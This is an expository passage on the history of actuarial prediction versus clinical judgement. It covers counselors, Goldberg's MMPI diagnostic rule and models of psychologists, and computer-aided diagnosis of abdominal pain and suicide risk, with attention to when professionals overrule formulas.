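By then Cogswell's group had stopped trying to build a substitute counselor and was designing a system for counselors to use. *Exploratory Study of Information-Processing Procedures and Computer-Based Technology in Vocational Counseling* (Cogswell, Estavan and colleagues, 1967) reports on the first phase, a design project that tested no forecasts. The US Office of Education partly funded this phase, after sending back the first proposal and asking SDC to include the counselors in the design.

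The group began by interviewing 87 counselors at 13 schools and colleges around the country. Each counselor sorted 48 cards describing counseling activities, first by how much effort each activity took and then by how much effort they would like to give it. Counselors wanted to spend less time on registration, schedule changes, test scoring and report writing. They wanted to spend more time with students and, to a lesser degree, to do research and find out what became of the students they had advised.

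Counselors from Monroe High School and Sepulveda Junior High School in Los Angeles took part in the design work. Those at Monroe complained that they had too little predictive information to help students make decisions, and that they had to rely mainly on subjective judgement for their recommendations. They asked for a system that would produce a formula on request. A counselor would name the outcome of interest, such as grades, success in a particular course or dropping out, and list the facts that might predict it. The computer would then fit the formula to data on past students, store it and apply it to any student the counselor chose. They also wanted regular follow-up of former students, with the results used to update the formulas.

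The 1965 study had lacked that follow-up. With it, a counselor could learn how many of the students she had been hopeful about had dropped out. But some of the plans still treated the counselor as the standard. At Sepulveda, where the head counselor sorted pupils into ability groups, the designers proposed a model that would simulate the sorting. They would judge its validity by comparing its groupings with hers, so a model that passed would also reproduce her mistakes.

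As the work went on, the SDC researchers became unhappy with it. Nearly all the ideas from the design meetings were about what the computer would do, with hardly any about what counselors would do with the time it saved. Their attitude data also suggested that working as a school counselor made people value data handling more. They began to fear that counselors would use the time saved to get more involved with data than with students.

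The evidence for this fear was mixed. In the card sort, counselors had said they wanted more time with students, but they were describing an ideal job, and people don't always use free time the way they say they would. The attitude data compared working counselors with counselors in training, which can't separate the effect of the job from differences in who takes it and stays in it. The researchers acted on the fear anyway and offered the counselors training in group counseling. All 12 at Monroe took it, and 9 started their own groups. The junior high school counselors declined because they thought their job was to deal with educational and vocational problems, not personal ones.

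Cogswell and colleagues also worried that counselors would trust the forecasts too much. They imagined a student named Tommy Jones with a predicted 0.95 probability of graduating. They wrote that people who know that such a figure describes a large group of similar students too often behave as though the prediction were certain.

This is a fear that counselors will defer too much to forecasts, and the example doesn't illustrate it very well. A counselor who assumes that students like Tommy will graduate will be right 19 times in 20, and the researchers offered no cases in which a counselor had followed a forecast against good evidence.

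Their other warning, which is harder to answer, was that counselors often use predictions to steer students toward the courses of action that make the predictions come true, so that a false model can become valid over time. Suppose a formula wrongly gives an eighth-grader little chance of getting into college, and her counselor therefore advises her not to take algebra. Without algebra she is less likely to get in, and when she doesn't, the forecast looks correct in the follow-up data. This was a practical problem for these schools, because the project had drafted an automated letter to help eighth-graders decide whether to take algebra the next year. It would also have affected any follow-up of SDC's 1965 forecasts. If schools had acted on the program's longer list of potential dropouts by giving those students less demanding courses, a high dropout rate among them could not have proved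 the program right.

The second phase was to install the system and test it in the schools. The plans for Monroe included a count of how often each kind of data was used, which would have shown whether counselors looked at the predictions. The student files were to hold items ranging from health records to religion, but not the counselors' own forecasts, which the schools would also have needed to learn whether counselors followed or overruled the predictions.

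## Psychologists given the result of a diagnostic rule

In the 1960s, Lewis Goldberg and his colleagues at the Oregon Research Institute in Eugene studied what clinical psychologists did with a forecast, a step the designers in Los Angeles never reached with counselors. They asked the psychologists to judge from a patient's personality test scores whether the patient was psychotic or neurotic. They measured how often the psychologists were right on their own, gave them practice, and finally showed them a simple rule's answer and let them overrule it.

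Psychiatrists of the period used "psychosis" for conditions such as schizophrenia, in which patients lose contact with reality, and "neurosis" for milder conditions such as chronic anxiety. The test was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of several hundred true-or-false statements. Psychologists usually read it as a profile of 11 scores, called scales. On most of them, 50 is the average for the general population, and a high score means the person answered like a particular group of psychiatric patients. The other scales detect careless or defensive answers.

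Paul Meehl had collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. He chose the problem because it seemed to suit clinicians. Experienced users of the test believed that the pattern of the scores mattered most, so that the same score could mean different things depending on the other scores. If they were right, Meehl wrote, adding up single scales should be "a very poor substitute" for reading the whole profile.

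### Five scores and a cut-off

Goldberg's rule adds up single scales. It uses five of the 11:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

L picks up implausible claims to virtue, Pa paranoia, Sc schizophrenia, Hy hysteria and Pt obsessive worry. A total of 45 or more means psychosis, and a lower total means neurosis. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, lists the average scores of Meehl's patients, which will do as an example. A patient with exactly those scores would have a total of

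50.6 + 60.7 + 69.6 − 67.3 − 71.2 = 42.4

and the rule's answer would be neurosis. If the patient's schizophrenia score were 73 instead of 69.6, the total would be 45.8 and the answer would be psychosis. Two people that similar can easily have the same illness, so the rule is probably right little more than half the time when the total is close to 45. Overruling it there would do the least harm.

The rule ignores six of the 11 scores and gives the other five equal weight, which loses little accuracy. Its total correlated 0.44 with the hospitals' diagnoses. The best possible weighted sum of all 11 scores, with weights fitted to these same patients, reached 0.46. Dawes reported a similar result for graduate admissions in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. He gave equal weight to applicants' test scores, their college grades and the selectivity of their college.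 The total correlated 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement. Equal weights also did better than weights that he fitted to half the students and then cross-validated.

### Judging alone, then with practice

In a separate-prediction study, Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience judge all 861 profiles. On average they were right about 62 per cent of the time, and the best of them about 67 per cent. Goldberg's rule was right for about 70 per cent of these patients, none of whom had been used to develop it. Calling every patient neurotic would have been right 53 per cent of the time, since that was the share the hospitals had diagnosed as neurotic. The psychologists' average was 9 percentage points above that baseline, and the rule was 17 points above it.

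The rule did not outperform the average psychologist in every group of patients. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives results for each of the seven groups. In one group of 92 patients, the average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.43 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.39 for the rule's total.

The study can't show whether the psychologists were too hopeful about patients, because Meehl made them spread their ratings over an 11-step scale in fixed proportions. A psychologist who thought nearly everyone was neurotic still had to rate some patients as highly psychotic.

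Goldberg then tried to train the judges to match the rule. They judged more profiles and learned the hospital's diagnosis each time, in some cases for as many as 4,000 practice judgements. None of them reached the rule's accuracy. Feedback probably failed in this task because judges learn very little from a single diagnosis when even the rule is wrong in 3 cases out of 10. A judge will often be right by luck after reading a profile badly, or be told she was wrong after reading it well.

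### With the rule's answer in front of them

In the last stage, the researchers gave some of the judges, including all the experts, the rule's answer for each profile. They also told these judges how accurate the rule was and let them decide whether to use it. In his 1968 article "Simple Models or Simple Processes?", Goldberg reported that the judges improved modestly, but every one of them would have done better by always giving the rule's answer. Later reviewers have often cited this result when advising professionals not to overrule formulas.

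The rule had only two possible answers, so a judge who overruled it had to choose the other one, and every judge must have overruled more correct answers than incorrect ones.

The judges' accuracy doesn't show how often they overruled the rule. Suppose the rule gets 70 profiles in 100 right, and a judge who sees its answers gets 66. She may have overruled it four times and been wrong every time, or overruled it 40 times and been wrong 22 times. In the second case she would have shown some skill at spotting the rule's errors, because someone who reversed 40 answers at random would be wrong about 28 times.

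Melton's counselors had also done worse than the equation they were shown, but only on average, whereas Goldberg's result held for each judge.

Dawes and colleagues describe a later experiment that Arkes, Dawes and Christensen modelled on Goldberg's. Participants tried to pick the winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award from past candidates. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70 per cent of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct choices. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer than 14, and the knowledgeable group did worse. Its members reported using the rule less often, even though they were more likely to remember who had won. None of the participants was making a professional judgement, but the result suggests that people with more knowledge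 may depart from a rule too often because they trust that knowledge too much.

### A formula built from the psychologist's own judgements

Goldberg's 1970 article attributes the judges' poor accuracy partly to inconsistency. Using Meehl's separate predictions, he built a formula for each of the 29 psychologists. Each formula used the weights on the 11 scores that came closest to reproducing the psychologist's ratings, rather than the diagnoses. The resulting weighted sum is a model of the psychologist. SDC's program also imitated a person, but it was based on a counselor's account of how he worked, while Goldberg used only the judgements themselves.

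He then compared each model and each psychologist with the hospitals' diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's 0.31. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of comparisons.

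It may seem odd that a copy should be better than the original, especially since Goldberg's models contained no information about who was actually psychotic. He explained it with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the scores, and Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and her model. G is the correlation between her model and the best weighted sum. C is the correlation between the errors of the two weighted sums. It is positive if the judge tends to rate patients as more psychotic than her model does when their diagnoses are also more psychotic than the best sum predicts. This would happen if she could see meaningful patterns.

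The model's accuracy is G × Re. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Re was 0.46, so the model's accuracy was 0.31. Multiplying this by Rs, which was 0.77, gives 0.24 for the first part of the psychologist's accuracy. With C at 0.08, the second part was about 0.05. The psychologists lost about 0.07 in accuracy and regained about 0.05 by departing from their usual weighting of the scores.

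Those departures are a mixture of pattern reading and random error, which Rs can't separate, but there is direct evidence that such judges are inconsistent. Alpha Architect's *MMPI in actuarial diagnosis of psychological disturbance among college males* (2013) summarises a 1967 study of college men in which judges rated MMPI profiles and later rated them again. The two sets of ratings correlated 0.83. A formula reproduced the judges' decisions more closely, with a correlation of 0.91.

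In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, a paper from a 1971 conference on medical education, Rorer used simulated judges to show how this works. He and his colleagues at the Oregon institute programmed a computer to rate applicants in 11 different ways, such as taking the applicant's lowest score or multiplying two scores together. They then added random error until each simulated judge's ratings on two occasions would correlate only 0.60. For nine of the 11, a weighted sum fitted to the first set of ratings predicted the second set with a correlation above 0.60, because it captured most of the underlying method without the error.

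The simulation also shows that a model can fit a judge's ratings well without describing how the judge thinks. A weighted sum correlated 0.88 with the ratings of the judge who multiplied two scores instead of adding them. Goldberg's models may therefore fit the judgments of psychologists who do read patterns.

Inconsistency explains only part of the gap between the psychologists and Goldberg's rule. The models of the psychologists were perfectly consistent, but they correlated 0.31 with the diagnoses, well below the rule's 0.44. Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, which should cancel most of the random error and keep any insight they shared. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, which closed less than half of the gap, and modelling it brought no further gain. The psychologists must also have shared some mistaken ideas about which scores matter,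 and a model of them applies those ideas to every patient.

Goldberg proposed his method for situations where nobody has collected outcomes, so there is no way to fit an ordinary formula. Rorer went further and wanted medical schools to remove the human decision maker from selection "at the earliest possible moment". Both proposals imply that professionals should be wary of departing even from their own usual way of weighing the facts.

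### Detecting brain damage

Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, ran another study of whether psychologists override a rule, this time one for detecting intellectual deterioration. The rule compared a person's IQ with the level expected from their schooling and with the level expected from their occupation. For example, an average IQ in a former judge would count as a sign of deterioration. A formula combined the two comparisons into a total that classified the person as impaired or not.

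The researchers used the test records of 24 people, 12 of whom had brain damage that doctors had verified through medical tests, surgery or autopsy. Five licensed psychologists, with an average of about 14 years' experience in this kind of assessment, and five interns classified all 24 from their IQ test results, age, sex, education and occupation. They then classified the records again with the formula's score and classification printed on each and a note that the formula had previously shown "high predictive validity".

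| Correct classifications | 12 people without damage | 12 people with damage | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 11 | 9 | 20 (83%) |
| Interns alone | 9 | 6 | 15 (63%) |
| Interns with the formula | 10 | 6 | 16 (67%) |
| Experienced psychologists alone | 6 | 8 | 14 (58%) |
| Experienced psychologists with the formula | 11 | 7 | 18 (75%) |

The table understates the accuracy of both groups because Leli and Filskov counted a group as right about a person only if at least four of its five members were right. If five psychologists are each right 75 per cent of the time, independently of one another, four or more of them will be right in only about 63 per cent of cases. Leli and Filskov conclude that psychologists who use traditional methods are likely to do no better than chance, but a group score of 58 per cent is far above the 19 per cent or so that five people would get by tossing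 coins.

The formula got 20 of the 24 cases right. Without seeing its answers, one intern also got 20 right and everyone else got fewer. After seeing them, two of the five experienced psychologists got 20 and a third got 21, so three did at least as well as if they had always followed the formula. None of Goldberg's judges managed that. The intern who had matched the formula alone then missed one more case of brain damage and scored below it. The psychologist who got 21 must have overruled the formula at least once and been right more often than wrong when doing so, though a lead of one case in 24 could easily be luck.

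The experienced psychologists improved by giving fewer false alarms. The formula seems to have corrected their tendency to see damage where there was none, since their score for healthy people rose from 6 to 11, the same as the formula's. However, their score for people with damage fell from 8 to 7, although the formula got 9 right. They may have deferred too much and abandoned a correct judgement because the formula gave a wrong answer, but the published totals don't show whether this happened.

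The interns, who were more inclined to miss damage, hardly changed. Leli and Filskov suggest that the experienced group was more willing to use the formula. This is the opposite of the baseball result, where the more knowledgeable people used the rule less. The difference between interns and experienced psychologists may not replicate, since each group had only five people.

The psychologists' confidence would have been a poor guide to when they should override the rule. When they worked alone, the correlation between how sure they were and whether they were right averaged 0.13 for the experienced group and 0.19 for the interns. Watley had asked whether counselors know when to trust their own judgment, and these correlations suggest that most of the psychologists did not.

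The improvement was not statistically significant in either group. Everyone also judged the records first without the formula and then with it, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same records twice. The formula's 83 per cent accuracy is based on only 24 people, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63 to 95 per cent.

### Was the test fair to the psychologists?

Hospital psychologists normally meet the patient, read the case history and talk to the staff before making a diagnosis, but Goldberg's judges had only 11 test scores. This restriction made the comparison fair by Meehl's rules, but it limits what we can learn from the study about overrides. The judges could not discover an unusual fact that justified overruling the rule, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, because the only information the rule left out was six of the scores. Their overrides, based on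 a different reading of the same scores, failed. A psychologist who overrules the rule because of something she learned in an interview may do better.

Another objection is that the diagnoses used as the right answers could themselves be wrong. They came from the hospitals' own staff, who relied mainly on the patient's past and present behaviour. The rule's 70 per cent accuracy is therefore only the rate at which it agreed with the staff, and some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been better diagnoses than the hospital's. This objection applies much less to Leli and Filskov's results, because doctors had verified the brain damage.

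For 469 of the 861 patients, the staff had the MMPI results when they made the diagnosis. If they read the test the way Goldberg's judges did, the judges would look more accurate than they were. For 300 other patients, the staff had not seen the results. Averaging Goldberg's correlations with the diagnosis, weighted by the number of patients, gives about 0.31 for the typical judge and 0.48 for the rule where the staff had seen the test, and 0.18 and 0.34 where they had not. Both the judges and the rule did much worse in the second group, but the rule's lead was almost the same, so the staff's knowledge of the test can't explain why the judges were less accurate than the rule.

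### Patterns that the rule leaves out

The strongest challenge to Goldberg's conclusions concerns the patterns that clinicians said they could see. Researchers had looked for them for years without success. The abstract of Goldberg's 1969 paper on the search, which Gray (2013) reprints, lists the methods that had failed to improve on a simple weighted sum when cross-validated, including clinical experts, Bayesian techniques and the Perceptron, an early neural network. Goldberg also tested 65 patterns that clinicians commonly used. According to Ganzach, only one was significantly related to what the weighted sum had left unexplained, while about three would be expected by chance.

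Ganzach first looked for patterns in the judges' ratings. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, an earlier reanalysis of Meehl's data, had found that formulas including the "scatter" of a profile fitted the 29 psychologists' ratings better than a weighted sum did. Scatter measures how unequal a group of scores is. It is the square root of the summed squared distances from the group's average. If a patient scores 70 on both the paranoia and schizophrenia scales, the scatter of the two scores is 0. If the scores are 50 and 90, the average is still 70 but the scatter is about 28.

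The psychologists correctly treated more scatter among the scales associated with psychosis as a sign of psychosis. Hospital staff at the time would diagnose psychosis from one severe symptom, such as mania, even if the patient had no others, so a single very high score was stronger evidence than two moderate ones. More scatter among the neurotic scales pointed to neurosis.

Ganzach added both kinds of scatter to Goldberg's five scales and fitted the formula to a separate set of patients. Its correlation with the diagnoses of Meehl's 861 patients was 0.46, compared with 0.44 without scatter. When Ganzach swapped the two sets of patients, adding scatter raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.45. Scatter was also related to the diagnoses of the 300 patients whose staff had not seen the test results, so the staff's reading of the test does not explain the result. Psychologists who gave more weight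 to scatter among the psychotic scales tended to have a higher value of C in Goldberg's equation.

This qualifies the view of Dawes and his colleagues that only the weighted-sum part of a person's judgement is related to outcomes. Some of Goldberg's psychologists saw a real pattern that his rule left out. It helped them only a little, and they lost more accuracy through inconsistency and wrong weights than they gained from it. Once Ganzach had expressed the pattern as a number, a formula could use it too.

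Ganzach notes in another paper that people often expect experts to rely on intricate patterns more than novices do. Doing so would help only if the patterns predicted the diagnoses. The judges in Meehl's study also used a third pattern, a combination of the neurotic and psychotic scales that was unrelated to the diagnoses. A psychologist who overruled Goldberg's rule because a profile looked wrong to her could have been responding to any of the three patterns.

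## Hospital doctors and computer diagnoses in the 1970s

Goldberg's psychologists judged patients they had never met, and the hospital diagnoses used to score their judgments could be wrong. Surgeons who treat sudden abdominal pain are easier to test fairly, because they examine the patient and an operation often settles the diagnosis soon afterwards. In 1971 F. T. de Dombal, of the surgery department at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues compared how well doctors and a computer diagnosed such patients at the city's General Infirmary.

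Over 11 months, the researchers studied 304 emergency patients whose abdominal pain had started within the previous week. Almost half (149) had non-specific abdominal pain, which usually means that nobody found a cause and the patient got better. Another 85 had appendicitis, and most of the rest had one of five other conditions, such as an inflamed gallbladder or a perforated ulcer. Confusing non-specific pain with appendicitis can lead a surgeon to remove a healthy appendix or to wait until an inflamed one bursts.

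### How the program turned symptoms into probabilities

Doctors recorded the patient's history and examination on a standard form. The team coded the answers and entered them at a terminal in the department, and an English Electric KDF9 computer then displayed a probability for each diagnosis (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972, *Computer-aided Diagnosis*). The team had first tested the items and dropped any that clinicians interpreted in different ways (Hasman, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*).

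The program used Bayes' rule, which combines how common a disease is with how often people who have it show the patient's symptoms. The example below has 1,000 imaginary patients and only two possible diagnoses, in about the same proportions as in Leeds. The symptom rates are invented. The pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen in 75 per cent of patients with appendicitis and 25 per cent of those with non-specific pain. The abdominal muscles tense under the doctor's hand in 60 per cent of patients with appendicitis and 20 per cent of those with non-specific pain.

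| Patients | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 360 | 640 | 36% |
| Those whose pain has moved | 270 | 160 | 63% |
| Those whose pain has moved and whose muscles tense | 162 | 32 | 84% |

The last probability is 162 / (162 + 32). If the pain has moved but the muscles don't tense, 108 patients with appendicitis and 128 with non-specific pain remain, and the probability falls to 46 per cent. The calculation works the same way with more diseases and symptoms, but it has more steps.

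The calculation assumes that the two symptoms are unrelated among patients with the same disease. If tense muscles were more common in patients whose pain had moved, the second symptom would partly repeat the information given by the first. For example, suppose half, rather than a fifth, of the 160 patients with non-specific pain whose pain had moved also had tense muscles. The last row would then include 80 of them instead of 32, and the true probability of appendicitis would be 67 per cent, but the simple calculation would still give 84.

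The program also needs figures for how common each symptom is in each disease. The Leeds team took these from the records of 600 earlier patients, which makes the program's forecasts statistical predictions. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) tested whether experienced doctors could estimate the figures instead, as some researchers then thought, which would have saved years of record keeping. In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, they ran the program on 472 patients, once with the records and once with estimates from six clinicians. It was significantly less accurate with the estimates. SDC's program took its rules from a school counselor, so it may have had the same weakness.

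### The computer against doctors of different ranks

The 1971 study was a separate-prediction study. The team obtained the computer's diagnosis while the patient was on the ward but withheld it from the doctors because it might have influenced treatment. They compared each diagnosis with the final one, which usually came from an operation.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctor who admitted the patient | 44.8% |
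| House surgeon (the most junior doctor on the ward) | 72.2% |
| Registrar (a surgeon in training, above the house surgeon) | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor who saw the patient | 79.6% |
| Computer | 91.8% |

The first row is unfair to the admitting doctors because they saw patients earliest and the study left out everyone they had sent home. The fairest comparison is with the registrars, because the computer used their findings from when they first saw the patient. On the same information, the computer was right about 15 percentage points more often. The most senior doctor often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs had become clearer, but still made 62 errors, compared with the computer's 25. Eight of the computer's errors involved patients with conditions that the program couldn't name, and two involved patients whose data the doctors couldn't agree on.

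The senior doctors mostly erred towards appendicitis. They diagnosed it in 27 patients with non-specific pain, and diagnosed non-specific pain in six patients with appendicitis. The computer wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients and missed one case. The doctors therefore tended to expect worse than they found, whereas Melton's counselors had expected better. This may reflect caution rather than pessimism. Missing a burst appendix can kill the patient, so an unsure surgeon has good reason to lean towards appendicitis, and the forms recorded only one diagnosis for each patient, without probabilities. But a general preference for caution can't explain why the doctors also missed more cases than the computer did.

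De Dombal's group did not want the computer to replace doctors. They compared it to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard when it conflicts with other evidence, so they expected overrides and thought them proper. The 1971 study couldn't test whether overrides would help.

### A less impressive computer elsewhere

The computer was much less accurate outside the surgical ward. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, tested it on 1,196 patients in the same hospital's emergency department. This was again a separate-prediction study, in which doctors diagnosed patients first, using a structured case sheet, and the computer diagnosed them afterwards. The doctors were right 65.6 per cent of the time and the computer 65 per cent.

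One reason is that the program's figures came from surgical patients, while an emergency department sees many people with minor complaints. In the invented example, 36 per cent of patients had appendicitis. If only 10 per cent did, 45 of the 1,000 patients would have both symptoms and appendicitis, and another 45 would have both symptoms and non-specific pain. The probability of appendicitis for a patient with both symptoms would be 50 per cent, but a program still using the old proportions would calculate 84 per cent. Hasman notes that hospitals' referral policies differ in this way, and that doctors in different places also used the same terms to mean different things.

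Diagnostic aids generally performed better where they were developed than elsewhere. In *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) reviewed 32 studies of computer programs and other diagnostic aids. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive result in people with the disease and in people without it. This ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested an aid on new patients where it had been developed as when they tested it at an independent centre, and three times as high when the developers did the testing themselves. Testing on new patients is a form of cross-validation, but using patients from the same hospital is a weak test of how an aid will perform elsewhere.

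The largest unfavourable result came from Scotland. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested two programs on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. One was right in 48 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version in 56 to 62 per cent, while the doctors were right in 65 per cent. Supporters of the programs objected that one of the two could not recognise gynaecological or urological causes of pain, and that the study left out cases with no definite diagnosis. These are fair complaints about the exact figures, but they do little to restore the computer's earlier 12-point lead over senior surgeons.

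### Doctors' accuracy with the computer on and off

In Leeds, the doctors' own diagnoses improved while the computer trial was running and got worse after it ended. When the group tried a smaller desktop version, doctors who had been receiving the computer's results also drifted back towards their unaided accuracy once the results stopped.

If doctors had been copying the computer's answers, they would have lost the benefit as soon as the answers stopped. But they may also have examined patients more thoroughly while a research team was collecting every form, and less thoroughly after it left. Neither explanation requires the doctors to have learned anything lasting, and comparing the periods can't separate the two. The comparison also can't show what a doctor did when the computer disagreed with him, because it gives only averages over many patients.

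A much bigger study, coordinated by de Dombal, tried to separate the explanations. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres. In the first period, the baseline, doctors worked as usual. In the second, they had the form and a small computer that could give them its diagnosis immediately.

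The first doctor to see the patient diagnosed them correctly 45.6 per cent of the time in the baseline period and 65.3 per cent in the second. The share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Part of the improvement came simply from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. In the baseline period the first doctor wrote down no diagnosis for 14 per cent of patients, and the researchers counted each of these as an error. The figure later fell to 2 per cent. If the doctors were right about two thirds of the extra diagnoses, this would account for about 8 of the 20 percentage points of improvement. The rate of definite but wrong diagnoses also fell, so a greater willingness to commit to a diagnosis doesn't explain all of the improvement.

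### Forecast, form or feedback?

At four of the eight centres, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups that received different parts of the system. All the doctors used the form. Some also had the computer, some received regular reports on the accuracy of their own diagnoses, and some had both.

| What the doctors had | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 45.7% |
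| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and reports on their own accuracy | 68% or more at every hospital |

The form alone added 11 points, more than half of the gain from form and computer together. It contained no forecast, but it made the doctor ask every patient the same questions, which may have kept him from settling on a diagnosis before asking about something that contradicted it. The computer added another 8 points, and the reports added a few more. By contrast, thousands of practice judgements with feedback had not brought Goldberg's psychologists up to the level of his rule. The surgeons got their reports in addition to a better way of collecting the facts, whereas the psychologists had no say in which facts they got.

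Sutton's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) reviewed the trials and gave the computer less credit. He considered many of them badly designed, and attributed much of the improvement to structured data collection and some of it to feedback on doctors' performance. He advised researchers to concentrate on these and forget the computer. He was probably right that structured forms helped, but at some hospitals where the computer became unavailable and doctors kept filling in forms, the rates of burst appendixes and needless operations moved back towards their old levels. Forms don't always help. At Mora Hospital in Sweden, Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson's *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance in Patients with Acute Abdominal Pain* (2015) found that doctors using a structured schedule made a correct preliminary diagnosis for 54 per cent of 3,073 patients, compared with 58 per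 cent of 790 patients the year before.

De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991) later studied 12,506 patients at a London hospital and one in Yorkshire. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care in patients with acute abdominal pain?* reported that doctors with forms and a computer diagnosis did better than doctors with forms alone. But doctors with forms and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who saw a computer diagnosis for each patient. If that is right, much of what the computer contributed was knowledge that doctors could learn and remember, such as which symptoms distinguish appendicitis from pain that will pass. However, the study compared different periods and did not randomly assign patients.

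Liu and colleagues found only one randomised trial that measured how such aids affected patients. It covered 5,193 patients and assigned doctors to work without an aid or with one of three combinations of support. Doctors without an aid admitted 42.8 per cent of their patients to hospital, while those in the other three groups admitted 34.2 to 38.5 per cent. The groups did not clearly differ in burst appendixes or needless operations, which suggests that the large falls at the eight British centres were partly due to other changes over the same years.

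The trial's results on accuracy are harder to interpret. Unaided doctors detected 28.4 per cent of the patients who had the disease in question, and aided doctors detected 42.4 to 47.9 per cent, with almost no difference in false alarms. This difference in detection was large but not statistically significant. Patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment, so a trial with few doctors can provide limited statistical evidence even if it includes thousands of patients. Liu and colleagues also estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer.

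### Did the doctors overrule the computer?

The 1986 study came closest to testing whether doctors override a computer, since they could see its diagnosis and reject it. But Adams and colleagues didn't report how often doctors and the computer disagreed, or who was right when they did. They also didn't report whether doctors wrote down their first diagnosis before or after seeing the computer's, so even if we knew how often they agreed, we couldn't tell whether the doctors had followed the computer.

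The researchers reported that the computer was right in 68.2 per cent of the 5,739 cases where they knew both its diagnosis and the final one. Doctors with a form and a computer were right 64.8 per cent of the time. That was about 8 points better than doctors with the form alone, while the computer was 11.5 points better. The pattern only weakly resembles Goldberg's result, in which people given a rule's answer improved but would have done better by always accepting it. The resemblance is weak because the two percentages describe different sets of patients, and doctors often skipped the computer when they thought the diagnosis obvious. Including those cases would have raised the computer's accuracy to over 70 per cent.

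Adams and colleagues wrote that it would be a major disadvantage if doctors were to "fall under the spell" of the computer, but reported that this seemed not to have happened. A few doctors who disliked the system ignored it, and the others appeared to use it responsibly. This was an impression, and testing it would have required cases in which the computer was plainly wrong.

Liu and colleagues also describe a before-and-after study of 1,484 patients. Doctors with an aid were right about 78.1 per cent of the people who did not have the disease, while unaided doctors were right about 86.4 per cent. The aided doctors detected slightly more of the people who did have it, but that difference could have been chance. Perhaps the aid led some doctors to abandon correct judgements, or perhaps the patients in the two periods were different.

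Doctors most often disregarded the computer by not consulting it. In the 1986 study, doctors or research assistants obtained its diagnosis in 75 per cent of the cases where they were supposed to, and research assistants obtained about two fifths of those diagnoses. Clyma and Lancaster (1993) report in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* that seven health districts in north-west England tried the system without a research team in 1987, and only two were still using it routinely after 12 months.

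Hasman blames the time it took, since five minutes at the computer is a lot for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. He also suspects that doctors rarely feel they need a computer's help, and cites a study of trainee doctors treating fractures. Before consulting a computer, the trainees were more than 90 per cent confident in their diagnosis and treatment plan, but their diagnosis was correct less than 60 per cent of the time. A system that such doctors consult only when in doubt will therefore miss many of their mistakes.

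### A computer interview about suicide

In 1973 the psychiatrist John Greist, David Gustafson and their colleagues at the University of Wisconsin described a computer that interviewed patients with suicidal thoughts, without a doctor first collecting their symptoms, and predicted whether they would attempt suicide. The twenty-two patients who tried it preferred it to talking to a physician.

This program also used Bayes' rule, but with figures that people had estimated, according to the abstract reprinted in Alpha Architect's *A probabilistic system for identifying suicide attempters* (2013). The Leeds program had become less accurate when it relied on estimates, but the Wisconsin group had less choice about using them, because suicide attempts are rare enough that a clinic would need many years to collect records like those of the 600 Leeds patients.

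The group ran studies in which the computer and clinicians made separate predictions. In the first, which looked back at past cases, the computer was better at predicting attempts. In a 1974 comparison with experienced clinicians, the computer was better at recognising patients who went on to make an attempt and slightly worse at recognising those who did not. The clinicians therefore erred more on the hopeful side than the computer did, but, as with SDC's counselors, that alone doesn't show that they were optimistic.

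These results rest on very few suicide attempts. Time's *A computer may know* reported that the group had interviewed hundreds of depressed patients by computer and compared its predictions with therapists' in 72 cases. The computer had correctly identified three patients. A method that recognises only 3 attempters in 10 would still get three out of three about one time in 37. Even if the therapists had missed all three, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Overall accuracy would not help either, because with three attempts among 72 patients, predicting no attempts at all would be right 96 per cent of the time. And when a clinician prevents an attempt, her correct warning looks like a false alarm, as it does for the counselor who arranges tutoring.

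Later evidence is mixed. In *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, Levine, Ancil and Roberts studied 102 people admitted to hospital after deliberate self-harm, who answered questions on a computer and then saw a psychiatrist. The computer was again the better predictor, and the patient's personality influenced the psychiatrist's view of how ill the patient was. The computer may have done better because a questionnaire doesn't react to a patient's charm or hostility.

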